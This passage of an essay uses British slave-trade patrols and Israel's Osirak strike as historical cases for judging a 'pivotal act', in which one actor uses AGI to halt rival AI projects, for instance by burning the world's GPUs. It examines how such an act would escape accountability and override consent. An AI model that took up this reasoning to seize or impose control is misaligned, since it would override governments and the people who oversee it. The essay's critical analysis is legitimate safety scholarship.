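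Britain's campaign against the slave trade began mostly with treaties. Other governments agreed to let the Royal Navy search their ships, and courts with judges from both countries decided what happened to a captured vessel. British judges required this consent. In 1817 Sir William Scott ruled that Britain had no right to stop a French slave ship in peacetime, and said that no government had the right to free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe". But slave traders could escape a treaty by changing flags, so a single large country that refused searches could protect them all.

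Britain became more aggressive as the treaties failed. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's agreement. Brazil had accepted a treaty in 1826 in exchange for British recognition of its independence, and had banned the import of slaves in 1831, but it hardly enforced the ban. When Brazil announced in 1845 that it would let the arrangements for searching ships lapse, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and British courts try the cases. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. Brazil passed an effective law that September, and within about three years the slave trade to Brazil had almost disappeared.

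According to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about new figures assembled by economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, British anti-slavery patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and at the peak occupied more than 14% of the navy's fleet. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort and that it cost 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years.

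Only 0.05 percentage points of that was for ships, courts and diplomacy. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, such as the slave trade itself and exports to its sugar colonies. The figure for lost business is an estimate of what Britain would otherwise have earned, so it is less certain than the naval bill. Still, policing other countries seems to have cost Britain much less than obeying the rule at home. Britain bore both costs, whereas an actor that banned AGI for everyone else and kept its own would avoid the larger one.

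The patrols themselves caught only a small part of the trade. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) counts about 181,000 people freed by all governments, or about 6% of those carried off after 1807. Slave traders used faster ships, sent out decoys and bought insurance against capture. The number of people shipped rose again after 1846, when Britain increased demand for slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba by removing the duties that had protected its own sugar.

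Kaufmann and Pape nevertheless credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, because British pressure made Brazil and Cuba enforce their own bans. The two figures are compatible, since coercing governments worked far better than chasing ships. But *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that even the warships of 1850 succeeded only because the Brazilian state had become strong enough to enforce such a law, which it had not been in the 1830s, and its leaders had decided that a long conflict with Britain would be disastrous. A pivotal act carried out by machines might not depend, as Britain did, on a capable or cooperative government in the target country.

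French and American observers suspected that Britain's searches for slave ships were a pretext for controlling trade at sea. Leon-Ablan (2026) argues in *Geopolitics and institutional change* that the Napoleonic Wars were central to Parliament's support for the 1807 ban, because they had brought Britain new Caribbean colonies with much empty sugar land. Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary and later prime minister, did the most to escalate the campaign. In a thesis on him, McGregor finds a sense of moral duty mixed with a wish to advance British economic, political and imperial interests.

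On the other side, Gwee and Tan find that principled opposition to slavery best explains how members of Parliament voted on keeping the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape note that the naval bases in West Africa had almost no use at the time beyond the patrols, and that Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850. They trace the campaign to Protestant reformers who saw slavery as a sin for which God would punish England, and who often held the balance between the two main parties. Given these figures, I doubt that Britain was trying to enrich itself, but the reformers' sincerity did not keep the policy narrow.

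Britain's involvement in Lagos shows how a narrow policy can expand. In 1851 Britain intervened to install a ruler who would cooperate against the slave trade. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed the territory in 1861. British politicians generally did not want to pay for more colonies, but each step seemed necessary to protect the one before.

The people the navy freed had little say in what happened next. The 1807 law let officials enlist them in the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Many settled in villages around Freetown in Sierra Leone, where they had some choice. But between 1842 and 1863 officials sent more than 30,000 to the British sugar colonies, almost all against their will. Domingues da Silva and his co-authors conclude that the fate of those who settled in the Americas resembled that of slaves. Someone who uses force to rescue people can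 easily end up making other decisions for them.

On the override test, Britain treated weak and strong countries very differently. It forced Portugal and Brazil to comply, but it dropped its claim to check ships flying the American flag in 1841, suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests, and left Cuban waters in 1858 for fear of the American reaction. A pivotal act could not make such exceptions, because the strongest countries are the most likely to have rival projects.

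Britain's campaign against the slave trade was mostly narrow in scope. Britain did not try to govern Brazil, which kept slavery itself until 1888. The campaign was long, but it ended. Britain withdrew its warships from Brazilian waters once the trade there had stopped, and Parliament repealed the 1845 Aberdeen Act in 1869. Some governments signed treaties freely, others signed under pressure, and Brazil objected to the Aberdeen Act. Few people today think that Brazilian slave traders' objections should have stopped Britain, so an act can lack consent and still be right.

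Accountability is the most interesting test because British institutions kept interfering with the campaign. In 1840 a naval captain, Joseph Denman, destroyed a slave-trading station at Gallinas in West Africa. Two years later the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids, and one of the traders sued him. Denman won, but the case took six years and deterred other officers. In 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 to keep the patrols, after Palmerston and the prime minister threatened to resign. Brazilians had no vote on the campaign, but people other than those enforcing it could stop it.

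### The strike on Osirak

Iraq bought a nuclear reactor, known as Osirak, from France in 1976 and built it near Baghdad. Iraq said it was for research, but Israel believed it was part of a secret weapons programme. Diplomacy, sabotage and assassination did not stop the work, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Israel called this self-defence, and Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that it wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterwards might have released radiation. So here, too, waiting looked dangerous because the time to act was running out.

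The Security Council did not accept the argument. Twelve days after Israel's strike, it unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favour, as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq deserved compensation. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspectors, as Iraq had done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation.

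Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded from new Iraqi sources that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike delayed Iraq substantially, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Many people still regard the strike as a success, because Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991.

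A defender of the strike could reply that Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to help it, and there is no way to know whether it would have. But the evidence suggests that an attack can give a government a stronger reason to build the weapons the attacker fears. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can also drive the work underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

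In an opinion article on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer writes that the options after a strike on a country's nuclear program are more strikes, containment or regime change. Israel's government said in 1981 that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. An actor that burned the world's GPUs once would face the same three options with every advanced country at once.

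The strike itself is a clear case of overriding others without taking control of them. Neither Iraq nor any international body had consented to it. But it destroyed only one reactor and was over in minutes, and Iraq's government went on ruling Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, faced voters about three weeks later and won.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the five tests to each case. The last column describes a pivotal act by a single actor that has asked nobody's permission.

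| Test | US atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Britain and the slave trade, 1807–67 | Israel and Osirak, 1981 | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | None, though Russell's ultimatum would have overridden the Soviet government | Strong against Portugal and Brazil, weak against France and the United States | Complete, but against one project | Complete, against every government that resists |
| Scope | Very little of Soviet life | One trade, later the government of Lagos | One reactor | One technology, but possibly also chips, computing and research |
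| Duration | Four years, until the Soviet test | Sixty years, then withdrawal | One raid, with more against other countries later | As long as rivals remain dangerous, or as long as the actor chooses |
| Accountability | American voters and the Soviet army | Courts, Parliament and rival navies | Israeli voters, and a condemnation without penalties | Weak at first, and possibly none later |
| Consent | None to the monopoly; the Soviet Union refused the plan to end it | Treaties with some states, force against others | None | None |

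Each historical actor did badly on some tests, but each was also limited in some way. The Americans had few bombs and faced a large army. Britain needed other governments' help, and Israel could do little about what Iraq did next. None of them forced another great power to give up a weapon or a trade. A pivotal act has to overcome all of these limits to work, so the fact that earlier actors did not become world rulers is weak evidence that the next one would not.

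### Where the parallels break

AI could also make a pivotal act much faster than these earlier uses of power. Five years passed between the Aberdeen Act and Brazil's surrender, which gave British lawyers, admirals and members of Parliament time to object. The Soviet Union had four years to end the American nuclear monopoly. If an AGI could stop rival projects in a few weeks, a court that needed six years to decide a case would hardly have time to hear the first complaint.

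All three historical actors were states, and a private company might carry out a pivotal act. The East India Company was also private, and it conquered and governed much of India with an army that was for a time larger than Britain's. But it held its charter from Parliament, which regulated it increasingly closely and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Parliament could do this because the British state was still stronger than the company. An AI company able to carry out a pivotal act would probably be too strong for its government to control in this way.

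The historical enforcers also depended on large numbers of people. Many British sailors died of fever off West Africa, and opponents of the patrols used the deaths as an argument in Parliament. Officers like Denman had to worry about being sued for their actions. The American bombers of 1948 needed crews, and bases in a country that could have refused to host them. People usually obeyed, as the crews who bombed Osirak did, so depending on them didn't guarantee good behaviour, but it did make long campaigns difficult and public.

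If AI systems did the monitoring and the fighting, a campaign could continue for decades without the restraint that comes from casualties at home and officers who fear prosecution. A government could restore some of that restraint by making named officials personally liable for every order they gave to the machines. After a pivotal act, such a law would work only if the actor were still willing to obey a court.
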